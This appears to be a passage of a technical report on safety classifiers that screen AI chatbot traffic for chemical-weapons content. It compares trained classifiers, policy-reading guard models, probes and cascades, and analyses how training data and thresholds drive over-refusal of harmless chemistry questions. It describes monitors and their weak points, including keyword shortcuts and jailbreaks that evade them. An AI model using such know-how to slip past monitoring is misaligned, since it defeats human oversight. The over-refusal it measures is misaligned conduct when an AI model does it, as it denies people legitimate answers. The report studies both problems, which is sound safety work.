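The boundary also depends on which model is fine-tuned. Anthropic trained classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same data and settings. One was the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Another had been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the third had additional training to help with anything, even harmful requests. The base model produced the best input and output classifiers.

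Anthropic's explanation, that safety training leaves a model with a broader idea of harm than the constitution's, is plausible. But it doesn't obviously explain why the version trained to help with anything also did worse than the base model. Anthropic says the reasons are probably similar. Perhaps any training in how to respond to people leaves habits of refusing or complying that fine-tuning must overcome.

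In either case, a classifier built from a finished chatbot may inherit some of the over-refusal that the harmless list is supposed to prevent. The alternative to training a classifier is to give a model the rules and ask it for a verdict. This requires a finished chatbot, because a base model has not learned to follow instructions.

### Giving a model the policy at the time of use

Anthropic started with classifiers of that kind and had outside groups attack them before it turned to fine-tuning. In its 2025 paper, it compares its trained classifiers with three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is a larger model. One version received only an instruction, one reasoned in writing before deciding, and one received 32 examples from the training data. The trained classifiers stopped the most attacks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least to run.

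The comparison shows only that training on thorough examples works better than a brief instruction. The instruction Anthropic published for the simplest version is the short one it also wraps around conversations for its trained input classifier. It describes the danger in general terms and doesn't include the harmless list. A model given both lists might have done better.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models built for that use. They take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies to the content, and return a verdict. The developer can read the reasoning. OpenAI contrasts these models with the usual kind of classifier, which isn't given the policy and infers it from labelled examples, as Anthropic's classifiers do.

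The main attraction is flexibility. If a toxicologist points out that a policy omits antidotes, the developer can add a sentence and apply it to the next conversation. Anthropic's method is also flexible, because nobody has to collect examples by hand, but a new entry has no effect until the developer generates examples and retrains the classifier. OpenAI says that Safety Reasoner, the internal tool it based the public models on, lets it change a policy faster than it could by retraining. OpenAI often launches a new model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

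A policy written in advance can also cover subjects that a classifier's training left out. *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe instructions for AI agents doing professional work, tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard with a policy written for the test. The model detected 50.5% of the unsafe instructions, compared with 10.9% for a guard model with a fixed policy. Both rates are low, and a classifier trained on that kind of work might have done better than either model.

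Flexibility is less useful if the model doesn't follow the policy closely. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking content that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy. The content was now allowed, so the verdict should have changed to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. The guard model from *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), which was built specifically to apply policies written by its users, did so in only 36% of cases. Its accuracy also dropped by 7.4 percentage points when the same rules came in a different order.

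Li and colleagues trained their own guard model to name the rule behind each verdict, partly to fix this problem. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports the same deletion test on that model. It had flagged 182 items as unsafe under the full policy, and deleting the relevant rule changed the verdict for 44.5% of them. In the other cases, the model seems to have relied on a built-in standard of what is unsafe. None of these tests involved chemistry, and deleting a prohibition differs somewhat from adding an exemption. But a harmless list consists entirely of exemptions, and a model that still flags content after the rule against it is deleted may well also flag content that an exemption allows.

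So far, computing requirements have favoured trained classifiers. In the traffic that Anthropic sampled, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600, so most of a classifier's computing goes to reading, and a smaller model needs less of it. A model that reasons in writing also has to generate text, around 240 tokens per verdict in Anthropic's test. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some launches, even with a fast classifier screening subjects such as biology first. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers did no better, adding 23.7% to the computing needed to run the guarded model, or about 19% of the total. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that their successor adds roughly 1%. Most of that saving came from having a smaller classifier screen all traffic first and from running newer models more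 efficiently. Replacing that first classifier with the probe, which reuses computation that the guarded model has already done, then cut the remaining overhead about eightfold, although a probe can't apply a new policy by reading it.

Models that read policies are also getting smaller and faster. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes one with about 4 billion parameters that came within 0.2 points of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard on an overall measure of accuracy. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a system that takes an average of 240 milliseconds to find the relevant part of an editable set of policies and classify the content.

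*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform OpenAI's two new models, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. In the paper's hardest test, which counted an item as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of several policies, the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%.

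Mazza and Levi, of the AI company Plurai, got similar results by training only on synthetic examples. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model for each of four narrow policies, covering topics such as privacy and health advice. On test examples that people had written or checked, these models matched the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard on one policy and beat it by three or four percentage points on the others.

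Trained classifiers have a further advantage when a developer limits false positives, as Anthropic does. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier that had learned its policy in training with seven other open models, giving the written policy to those that could use one. The trained classifier and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger reasoning model, had similar F1 scores on harmful requests (88.8% and 88.5%). F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. But when each model could flag at most 5% of safe requests, the trained classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek only 46.6%. A reasoning model has usually reached a conclusion by the time it gives a verdict, so its scores cluster near 0 and 1. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging harmless requests therefore also misses many harmful ones.

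That is good evidence for training a classifier to give graded scores, but Ovalle and colleagues built both the classifier and the benchmark, and labelled the classifier's training data according to the same policy. The classifier also did worse than the best of the other models in three categories, including chemical weapons, where it caught 61.1% of harmful requests under the same 5% limit, compared with 65.6%. General results about trained classifiers may therefore not carry over to chemistry, where a harmless request can be worded very much like a harmful one.

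## Harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones

Harmless examples about topics such as soap, string theory and sandwiches can teach a classifier that ordinary chemical vocabulary is safe, but it may still flag any request that names a nerve agent. Researchers use the term "easy negatives" for harmless examples that look nothing like the harmful ones. The usual remedy is to add near-boundary harmless examples, which share the topic and vocabulary of a harmful request, but developers disagree about how closely these should resemble harmful requests.

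### How a classifier learns to react to words

A classifier can learn to rely on a single word even when few of its training examples contain it. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using data in which certain actors' names were associated with one kind of review. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the classifier misclassified every test review that combined the name with the opposite opinion. Even 0.1% had a significant effect, and names that occasionally appeared in both kinds of review still influenced the classifier. So a few harmless examples that mention nerve agents may not stop a classifier from treating the term as a sign of harm.

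Safety classifiers have the same weakness. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that existing ones often rely too much on keywords that happen to correlate with a label, and do much worse when those keywords change. *The Illusion of Intent* tested linear probes, the kind of simple classifier that Anthropic uses to screen all traffic. Its measure was AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1.0 and random guessing scores 0.5. Removing telltale words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means they usually scored harmful prompts below harmless ones. Anthropic's probes had different training data and may do better.

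Classifiers can also learn misleading cues other than individual words. Astroware AI at first translated only the harmful half of its training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* into other languages. The classifier learned to associate non-Latin script with harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

Near-boundary examples help keep a classifier from relying on single words. Suppose the word "bleach" appears in 90 harmful training examples and 10 harmless ones. A classifier that used only that word would put the chance of harm at 90%. If the developer adds 80 harmless examples about bleach, the figure drops to 50%, and the classifier has to use the rest of the sentence to tell harmful from harmless.

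### A pair of questions about bleach

Someone might ask, "Why does the label on my bleach say not to mix it with other cleaners, and what should I do if I already have?" The harmful version is a request for help using the same products to injure someone. Both requests mention bleach, other cleaners, mixing and the effects on a person, but they differ in what the person asking wants.

*HaloGuard 1.0* calls such a harmless counterpart a paired counterfactual, because it is what the request might have been if only the intent had changed. The bleach pair is harder to classify than Anthropic's pair of mustard and mustard gas, where the product's name is enough to tell the requests apart. A classifier might still learn to rely on particular words in the bleach pair, such as "injure", but those words are at least evidence about intent.

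Pairs of harmful and harmless examples can't help with ambiguous questions like those in DualChem. The two examples in a pair share a topic but differ in purpose, and the text of these questions doesn't show a purpose.

### How HaloGuard builds its training data

In July 2026, Astroware published HaloGuard, two downloadable classifiers with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters that read only the user's request. Their constitution contains 29 written policies on harmful subjects, including chemical weapons, and 17 on ordinary harmless ones such as general science, programming and daily life. Astroware divides these 46 policies into 2,940 subcategories and generates examples for each.

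*HaloGuard 1.0* also defines a harmless category for each harmful policy. For chemical weapons, this category covers treaty discussion, laboratory safety, decontamination, historical analysis and chemistry education without operational detail. Anthropic's published list doesn't include treaty discussion or decontamination.

Astroware builds the pairs as follows:

1. For each harmful subcategory, the policy records the words it shares with legitimate uses, and the uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. In the published example, about arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and the legitimate uses include forensic fire investigation and lighting campfires.
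2. Each harmful subcategory gets a harmless counterpart on the same topic. Its purpose comes from one of nine fixed angles: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological. The description of the counterpart names four to six real laws, agencies, incidents or similar references, and it forbids operational detail. If a counterpart is missing, the software that assembles the data reports an error.
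3. A language model writes the harmful request and its harmless twin together, imitating the length and tone of a real prompt.
4. Astroware puts both kinds of request through the same disguises, such as role-play and odd formatting, so that the disguise gives no clue to the label.
5. Automatic checks compare each label with the policy, remove accidental refusals, and reject or rewrite harmless examples that have drifted into usable instructions.
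6. Each pair, with all its variants and translations, goes entirely into the training data or entirely into the test data. Otherwise a good test score might only mean that the classifier had seen the topic before.

Near-boundary harmless examples make up 47.9% of the resulting 1.26 million records, more than the harmful examples (35.0%) or the general harmless ones (17.2%).

The two groups of harmless examples are meant to reduce different errors. Near-boundary examples are for boundary errors, where the classifier blocks a harmless question that resembles a harmful one, such as the question about the bleach label. General harmless examples are for baseline errors, where it blocks an ordinary request, such as one for a sandwich recipe, because the formatting is unusual. Some of the general examples imitate a jailbreak by adding role-play or a claim of authority to an innocent request, since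 classifiers often overreact to these.

Astroware says that earlier constitutional classifiers grouped all harmless data together and so confused the two problems. That is a little unfair to Anthropic, which listed three groups of harmless data and tested them separately. But most entries in those groups have little to do with weapons, so they probably do more to reduce baseline errors than errors on harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones.

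HaloGuard's harmless examples favour explanation over practice, because the nine angles are mostly ways of studying a subject and the checks remove operational detail. They cover a historian of chemical warfare well, the person with the bleach who wants practical advice less well, and a process chemist who needs temperatures and quantities hardly at all. Anthropic's list also favours explanation.

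### HaloGuard's error rates

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports averages over seven public benchmarks, on which the best of the other open classifiers had an F1 score of 87.0%.

| Measure | 0.8 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| False-positive rate | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| False-negative rate | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| False-negative rate after correcting benchmark labels | 3.1% | 3.4% |

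The figures for the larger model are uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives it a false-positive rate of 4.7% and a false-negative rate of 7.7%. The extra size reduces false positives in one set of figures and false negatives in the other.

The corrected rates come from a review of 1,420 errors. Astroware concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks, which had labelled requests such as "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. It found the benchmarks wrong in only 3% of the false positives, so nearly all the false positives were real over-refusals. Astroware judged the errors against its own constitution, so the low corrected miss rates are less impressive. The finding about false positives is more convincing because it reflects badly on the company's own product.

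These benchmarks cover general harms such as toxic language, violence and fraud. None is specifically about chemistry, and Astroware does not report a separate result for its chemical weapons policy. Averages can hide a weak category, as they did for Ovalle and colleagues, whose classifier did well overall but less well on chemical weapons.

The averages don't show that the pairs work, either. Astroware didn't retrain HaloGuard without the pairs, so the good results could come from them, the amount of data or the imitation of real prompts. HaloGuard's largest leads were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and its training data imitated prompts from the training portions of both datasets. A classifier can also do well on alarming vocabulary without HaloGuard's method. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes one,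 trained on an existing public dataset, that wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of innocent questions that sound dangerous. HaloGuard's averages come from other benchmarks, so these figures can't be used to rank the two classifiers.

Pairing did not fully solve the language problem either. Astroware now translates both halves of each pair, but the smaller model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, such as Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The company blames thin coverage of these languages, and for the Indic group it recommends more and cleaner harmless examples that lie close to the boundary with harmful ones.

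### A direct test of harmless counterparts

The best evidence that pairs help comes from research on political manipulation. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to train a language model itself, rather than a separate classifier, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. When they trained the model only on refusals of harmful political requests, its refusal rate on the harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%. This is a more extreme case of what Zhang and colleagues saw with illegal compounds.

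In another comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added 4,986 harmless counterparts of harmful requests to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless requests but failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones.

That trade-off looks good for political persuasion. A developer worried about chemical weapons might reject it, since even a few additional misses could matter more than annoying hundreds of users. A developer using a classifier could perhaps recover some of the lost detections by lowering its threshold, but López-Ávila and colleagues had no separate classifier to test this on.

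### Why Anthropic left such examples out

Anthropic used near-boundary examples in its prototype but dropped them from its chemical weapons classifiers. They were part of its automated red teaming, in which a language model invents jailbreaks and the successful ones become harmful training examples. To balance these, Anthropic generated a similar number of harmless conversations about harmful topics. Its examples include questions about what a nerve agent is, how civilians can protect themselves and whether international law bans chemical weapons. The jailbreaks and the harmless conversations together generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

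Anthropic found that data from automated red teaming improved the prototype. But in preliminary experiments for the chemical weapons classifiers, the "benign" examples from red teaming were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier, so Anthropic left out all the red-teaming data, including the attacks.

Anthropic's sample questions are, if anything, further from the boundary between harmless and harmful than HaloGuard's twins are. Asking whether a treaty bans chemical weapons is very different from asking how to make one. If closeness to harmful questions were the only cause of the damage, HaloGuard should have shown more of it.

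Wrong labels are a more likely cause. A language model wrote Anthropic's harmless conversations from a list that included harmful topics. Some had several turns, so a conversation could begin with civil defence and move on to something the constitution forbids while keeping its harmless label. Anthropic says it kept attacks only if they got an answer to the original harmful question, but it describes no similar check on the harmless conversations. HaloGuard's pipeline checks labels against the policies and specifically searches for examples labelled harmless that contain operational detail.

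Mislabelled examples do the most damage near the boundary, because they resemble the requests that the classifier must catch. Suppose the training data contain 100 correctly labelled harmful requests of some kind, and that 20 of the supposedly harmless examples ask for the same thing. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, the score that minimises its training loss is the share with the harmful label:

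$$\frac{100}{100+20} \approx 0.83$$

With one mislabelled example instead of 20, the score would be 0.99. The classifier would probably catch a plain request at either score. A disguised request starts with a lower score, so a similar drop could take it below the threshold.

Label quality is probably only part of the explanation. The harmless counterparts worked well for López-Ávila and colleagues even though nobody checked the model's answers, although the generator did discard off-topic pairs. Their method trained the model to keep responding to those requests as it had before, so a mislabelled request would do less harm than it would to a classifier.

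Some of the noise may come from the rules. Anthropic never defined the "very basic or vague" information about chemical weapons that its harmless list allows, and checking can't correct a label if the constitution doesn't establish what the right label is. HaloGuard's rule is clearer because it depends on intent and operational detail. But language models do the checking, and their judgements in dual-use chemistry agree only weakly with experts' judgements.

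The two developers also have different aims. Anthropic wants to stop determined attackers in one very dangerous field, while Astroware wants good average performance across many. Still, Astroware is more cautious about chemistry than its general method suggests, because it puts chemical weapons in its "critical" tier, where it deliberately defines harmless content narrowly.

So label quality is a good explanation of the disagreement, but nobody has tested it. Anthropic gives no figures for its preliminary experiments, and Astroware has no baseline version trained without pairs. One could test the explanation by training the same chemical weapons classifier on near-boundary examples with and without expert-checked labels, and comparing the false positives and misses.

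Anthropic has since moved somewhat towards Astroware's position. In January 2026, it proposed "targeted synthetic data generation to teach classifier models the intended decision boundary" as future work on false positives. It also suggested improving the training data through automated red teaming, the source it had left out a year earlier. It didn't say how closely the new examples should resemble the harmful ones or who would check their labels.

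When it is unclear whether an example is harmful, developers could give it a soft label, which is a probability such as 0.6, instead of an ordinary label of 0 or 1. Anthropic trained its probe on soft labels from another classifier and found that ordinary labels led to similar performance. That comparison used Anthropic's general training data, so soft labels might still help with ambiguous examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless.

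## Setting the threshold between blocking and answering

However carefully a developer chooses the training examples, it still has to set the threshold, which trades missed attacks against wrongly blocked questions.

### Anthropic's calibration rule

Anthropic had two thresholds to set for its 2025 chemical weapons classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. It tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that caught the most attacks in a collection of jailbreaks, while keeping false positives within three limits. In symbols, it looked for

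$$\max_{\theta_{\text{in}},\,\theta_{\text{out}}} \mathrm{TPR}(\theta_{\text{in}},\theta_{\text{out}})$$

subject to

$$F_{\text{multi}} - F^{0}_{\text{multi}} \le 0.5\%, \qquad F_{\text{single}} \le 5\%, \qquad F_{\text{OR}} - F^{0}_{\text{OR}} \le 5\%.$$

TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of jailbreaks that the system catches. $F$ is the false-positive rate of the whole system at the chosen thresholds, and $F^0$ is the rate for the guarded model without classifiers. The subscripts stand for three sets of requests:

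- "Multi" is for conversations of several turns from WildChat, a collection of a million logged conversations with ChatGPT that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024.
- "Single" is for WildChat conversations with only one request.
- "OR" is for OR-Bench, a benchmark that Cui and colleagues built in 2024 to measure over-refusal.

WildChat shows how a system treats everyday users. OR-Bench tests for over-refusal directly, which may be why Anthropic accepts ten times as many added refusals there as on multi-turn WildChat. The 5% limit on single requests includes the guarded model's own refusals, so if the model alone refused 3% of those requests, the classifiers could add only two percentage points.

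The system blocks when either classifier's score passes its threshold, so false positives from both count toward a single limit of 0.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations. If the input classifier flagged 0.4%, the output classifier could add only another 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic searched over pairs of thresholds to find the pair that caught the most attacks within that limit.

None of the limits is specific to chemistry. Suppose 2% of the multi-turn conversations were about chemistry. A system that flagged a quarter of those and nothing else would add 0.5 percentage points overall, which is within the limit, but chemists would find the system close to useless.

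The rule also doesn't depend on how bad a missed attack would be. It sets a limit on over-refusal and then maximizes the share of attacks caught within that limit. A developer more worried about misses could instead set the share of attacks the classifier must catch and then minimize false positives.

### Why most flags are wrong

Most flags are wrong when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a system receives a million requests, 20 of them harmful, and flags 19 of those 20 (95%). The number of harmless requests it also flags depends on its false-positive rate.

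| False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 19 | 0.5% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 19 | 3.7% |
| 0.002% | about 20 | 19 | 49% |

If the system wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, it handles 99.95% of all requests correctly, but about 26 of every 27 flags are mistakes. For about half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one in every 50,000 harmless requests.

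The general formula for the share of flags that are right, which statisticians call precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ is the share of those that the system catches and $f$ is the false-positive rate. When $\pi$ is tiny, the false alarms in the denominator outweigh everything else. Improving $r$ hardly helps: catching all 20 harmful requests instead of 19 would raise precision at the 0.05% rate only from 3.7% to 3.8%.

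The result depends heavily on the assumption that harmful requests are so rare. If 2,000 of the million were harmful, the system with the 0.05% rate would catch 1,900 and still wrongly flag about 500, so 79% of its flags would be right. Developers can only estimate the real number of harmful requests, since they can't count the ones their classifiers miss.

A system whose flags are mostly wrong may still be worth having. At the 0.38% rate, it blocks 200 harmless requests for every harmful one. If answering a harmful request is $N$ times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request whose chance of being harmful is above $1/(N+1)$. Someone who thinks helping with a chemical weapon is thousands of times worse than refusing a student's harmless question would accept 200 wrongful blocks to stop one harmful request.

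But this reasoning applies to the requests nearest the threshold, which are more often harmless than flagged requests are on average. A system could wrongly block an average of 200 requests for each harmful one it catches, while the last small reduction in its threshold added 5,000 wrongful blocks and caught one more harmful request. The developer has to decide whether that last reduction was worth it.

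### From 44% to 0.38 points

The Anthropic prototype that withstood two months of attacks refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's chat service. The company had put robustness first in designing the classifiers and setting their thresholds. In the example above, a system with that refusal rate would block around 440,000 harmless requests to catch at most 20 harmful ones.

An improved version for the same range of weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on the same service. Raising a threshold without improving the classifier lets more attacks through, but robustness generally held up or improved as refusals fell, both here and in Anthropic's 2026 systems, so higher thresholds can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic had also expanded its harmless list, trained on more data and rewritten the examples in more ways, which could all help a classifier separate harmful requests from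 harmless ones. It didn't report how much each change contributed to the drop.

Anthropic tested the chemical weapons classifiers on 5,000 conversations picked at random from free and paying users. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the guarded model's own refusal rate, or 19 extra refusals. With so few, chance alone could move the result by about 0.17 points in either direction.

Not all of the drop from 1.74% to 0.38 points should count as technical progress. The later classifiers looked for only one kind of weapon and ignored biology, so there were fewer harmless questions they could mistake for dangerous ones. Still, the result suggests that the calibration worked. Anthropic had allowed refusals to rise by 0.5 points on other people's conversations with ChatGPT, and they rose by slightly less than that on its own users' conversations. The increase was larger for chemistry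 questions.

### A cheap check before a careful one

In January 2026, Anthropic described a cascade in which a linear probe that uses little compute passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The whole system flags 0.05% of traffic. Out of a million requests, the probe would pass on 55,000, and the system would answer all but about 500 of those.

Since a flag from the probe only triggers the second classifier, the developer can set the probe's threshold low. The threshold needs to be low because the second classifier never examines an attack that the probe misses. If the probe caught 99% of attacks and the second classifier caught 96% of those, the system would catch about 95% of all attacks.

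Anthropic explains its choice of threshold most clearly for an earlier cascade, which used a small separate classifier instead of the probe. It set the small classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of internal red-teaming examples, and about 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier. It set the larger classifier's threshold by limiting false positives, as it had in 2025. On its own, the larger classifier could flag no more than 0.1% of WildChat.

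In the final system, the probe still has a say after it escalates a case:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Here $z$ is a raw score, and a score of 0 means a 50% chance of harm. Suppose a farmer asks how a pesticide affects the nervous system. The probe scores the exchange at 2, an 88% chance of harm, and the separate classifier scores it at −4, about a 2% chance. The combined score is −0.7, or about 33%. With a blocking threshold of 50%, the farmer would get an answer, although the probe alone would have blocked it.

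Combining two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. Anthropic compared how its classifiers ranked a set of jailbreak attempts and found that the probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the probe and the separate classifier miss different attacks, but weaker evidence about over-refusal, because the comparison didn't cover harmless questions.

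### Reducing the probe's false alarms

A classifier that scores an answer after every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk of such a system as the probability that a safe answer sets it off at any point. If higher scores mean more danger, the risk is

$$P\Big(\max_{t}\, s_t > \theta \;\Big|\; \text{harmless}\Big),$$

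where $s_t$ is the score after token $t$ and $\theta$ is the threshold. If each token in a 600-token answer had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, the answer as a whole would have a chance of about 0.6%. Scores of neighbouring tokens are usually similar, so the real risk grows more slowly with length. But a developer still has to count false alarms per answer, since a rate that looks negligible per token may not be.

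Averaging the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, as Anthropic does in training, reduces this risk. If 15 tokens score −3 and one, the name of a pesticide, scores 10, the average is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of harm. The pesticide's score alone would correspond to near certainty. A passage of real instructions would score high on many tokens in a row, so its average would stay high.

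Anthropic tried smoothing over windows of different lengths, and the probe stopped the most attacks at around 16 tokens. Much shorter windows did worse, and so did much longer ones, probably because a long average can dilute a short harmful passage. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it stores one number instead of the last 16.

The weighted loss, which gives the most weight to the probe's most confident predictions of harm, also reduces false alarms. Suppose a harmless answer has 100 positions, with an average score of 3 at ten of them and −3 at the rest. The ten high-scoring positions receive about 98% of the weight, so the loss is about 3.0. If all positions counted equally, the 90 low-scoring positions would bring the loss down to about 0.35. Training with the weighted loss therefore penalizes a brief false alarm much more heavily.

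Anthropic set every version of the probe to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and then compared how many attacks got through. It didn't directly report how many false alarms either technique prevents. Fewer false alarms allow a lower threshold, as with the harmless list, so part of the improvement against attacks probably came from handling harmless text better.

### What brought the rate down to 0.05%

Anthropic announced the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The company also measured three other designs on live traffic, and the results don't support attributing the drop to the cascade and the probe.

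| Design | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (the older design) | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then the probe and a larger classifier combined (the final system) | 0.050% |

The older design, as Anthropic rebuilt it for this comparison, refused only 0.073%, so about 93% of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% appears without any change of architecture. The remaining drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%, is a reduction of a little under a third.

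Several other things differed between the 2025 and 2026 measurements. In 2026, Anthropic set the older design's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, which was stricter than the 2025 rule allowing 0.5 added points on long conversations and 5% on single requests. It also reported the new rates as shares of queries, whereas the 0.38 points came from a sample of conversations. A long conversation gives a classifier several chances to raise a flag, so the same system would usually have a higher rate per conversation than per query. The 2026 classifiers also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, which would have raised the refusal rate. Anthropic doesn't separate these effects, but the stricter calibration probably explains much of the difference.

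Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final system, which had a refusal rate nearly 40% higher than the cascade without a probe. Anthropic preferred the final system for its low cost and its resistance to attacks. The probe may explain the extra refusals, since it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. But they may instead come from differences in how people use the models, since the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two intermediate ones guarded Claude Opus 4. The gap is also small, at about 140 refusals per million queries.

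Anthropic's paper leaves some doubt about what the 0.05% measures. According to the main text, the figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, which usually means running a system on live traffic without acting on its decisions. But according to a caption, the rates for all four designs come from the first week after deployment.

The company's announcement also calls the figure a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are almost the same if harmful requests are as rare as in the example of a million requests. If harmful requests are more common, some of the 0.05% are correct refusals, and the system refuses harmless queries less often than the figure suggests. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the flags were correct.

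### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's two-stage screening system also starts with a check that takes little compute, but this check identifies the topic instead of signs of harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an early version, which covered only biology and used a reasoning model for the second check. OpenAI used the same arrangement for all traffic to its GPT-5 reasoning models.

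A topic filter is supposed to send all biology questions, even the most ordinary, to the reasoning model, so whether the system wrongly blocks an ordinary question depends almost entirely on that model. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe usually has to flag an ordinary question as suspicious before the second classifier examines it. The topic filter has an advantage against attacks, though, because a disguised request can still be recognisably about biology even when it doesn't look harmful.

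OpenAI set the topic filter's threshold by requiring a minimum catch rate, the reverse of Anthropic's 2025 rule. The filter had to recognise at least 95% of biology content in a test set resembling real traffic. It recognised 96.0%, and 73.7% of what it escalated was about biology. The other 26.3% went through an unnecessary second check, which is a minor problem. The 4% of biology content that the filter missed is more worrying, because the reasoning model never examined it.

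OpenAI tested the reasoning model on a deliberately hard set of expert-labelled examples, made up of jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline cases of dual-use biology. The model flagged 83.8% of the content it should have, and 64.7% of its flags were correct.

The second figure doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, because precision depends on how much of the test set is dangerous. OpenAI doesn't give that proportion, but if half of the examples were dangerous, the model must have wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. The examples were chosen to be difficult, so that rate is less alarming than it would be for everyday questions. OpenAI says it put catching dangerous content first, and that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses as a result. It doesn't report the share of all traffic blocked, so its over-refusal can't be compared with Anthropic's.

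OpenAI's version for GPT-6 Astra, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity, runs several topic classifiers, some of which read the guarded model's activations as Anthropic's probe does. It escalates content if any classifier flags it, which makes the filter less likely to miss a relevant conversation but requires more second checks.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has activation classifiers that look for signs that the model is about to write something harmful. If they find any, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the answer continues, so a false alarm causes only a short delay.

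## Measuring over-refusal on chemistry questions

Anthropic's 2025 chemical weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, averaged over conversations on every subject. Most people who use a chatbot aren't asking about chemistry, so this average is a poor estimate of how much more often chemists are refused.

### Three chemistry tests of the 2025 classifiers

Anthropic also ran three tests on chemistry alone. The first used WildChat, the collection of logged ChatGPT conversations that had helped set the thresholds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked out the conversations about chemistry, and Anthropic drew 1,000 at random from those it had identified with at least 99% confidence, half with a single request and half with several turns. The guarded model refused 3.6% of them on its own, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, so about 7% went unanswered.

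The other two tests used exam questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of subjects, from school to professional level. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions meant to be hard even for someone with a search engine.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat service | 5,000 random conversations on any subject | 0.38 points added by the classifiers |
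| WildChat chemistry | 1,000 conversations about chemistry | 3.4% blocked by the classifiers, after 3.6% refused by the model |
| MMLU chemistry | Exam questions below graduate level | 1.50% false positives |
| GPQA chemistry | Graduate-level questions | 26.05% false positives |

The classifiers blocked chemistry conversations about nine times as often as conversations in general. They blocked GPQA's chemistry questions about 17 times as often as MMLU's. But if one conversation in a thousand were at GPQA's level, blocking 26% of those would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall block rate.

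The WildChat result has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Some of the blocks may also have been correct. Anthropic describes the conversations as benign, but its published selection prompt screens only for requests for chemistry information, including requests about buying chemicals and storing dangerous ones. Exam questions give a less ambiguous false-positive rate, since nobody writes them to obtain a weapon, but they don't resemble what most people ask a chatbot.

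### Why the harder questions fared worse

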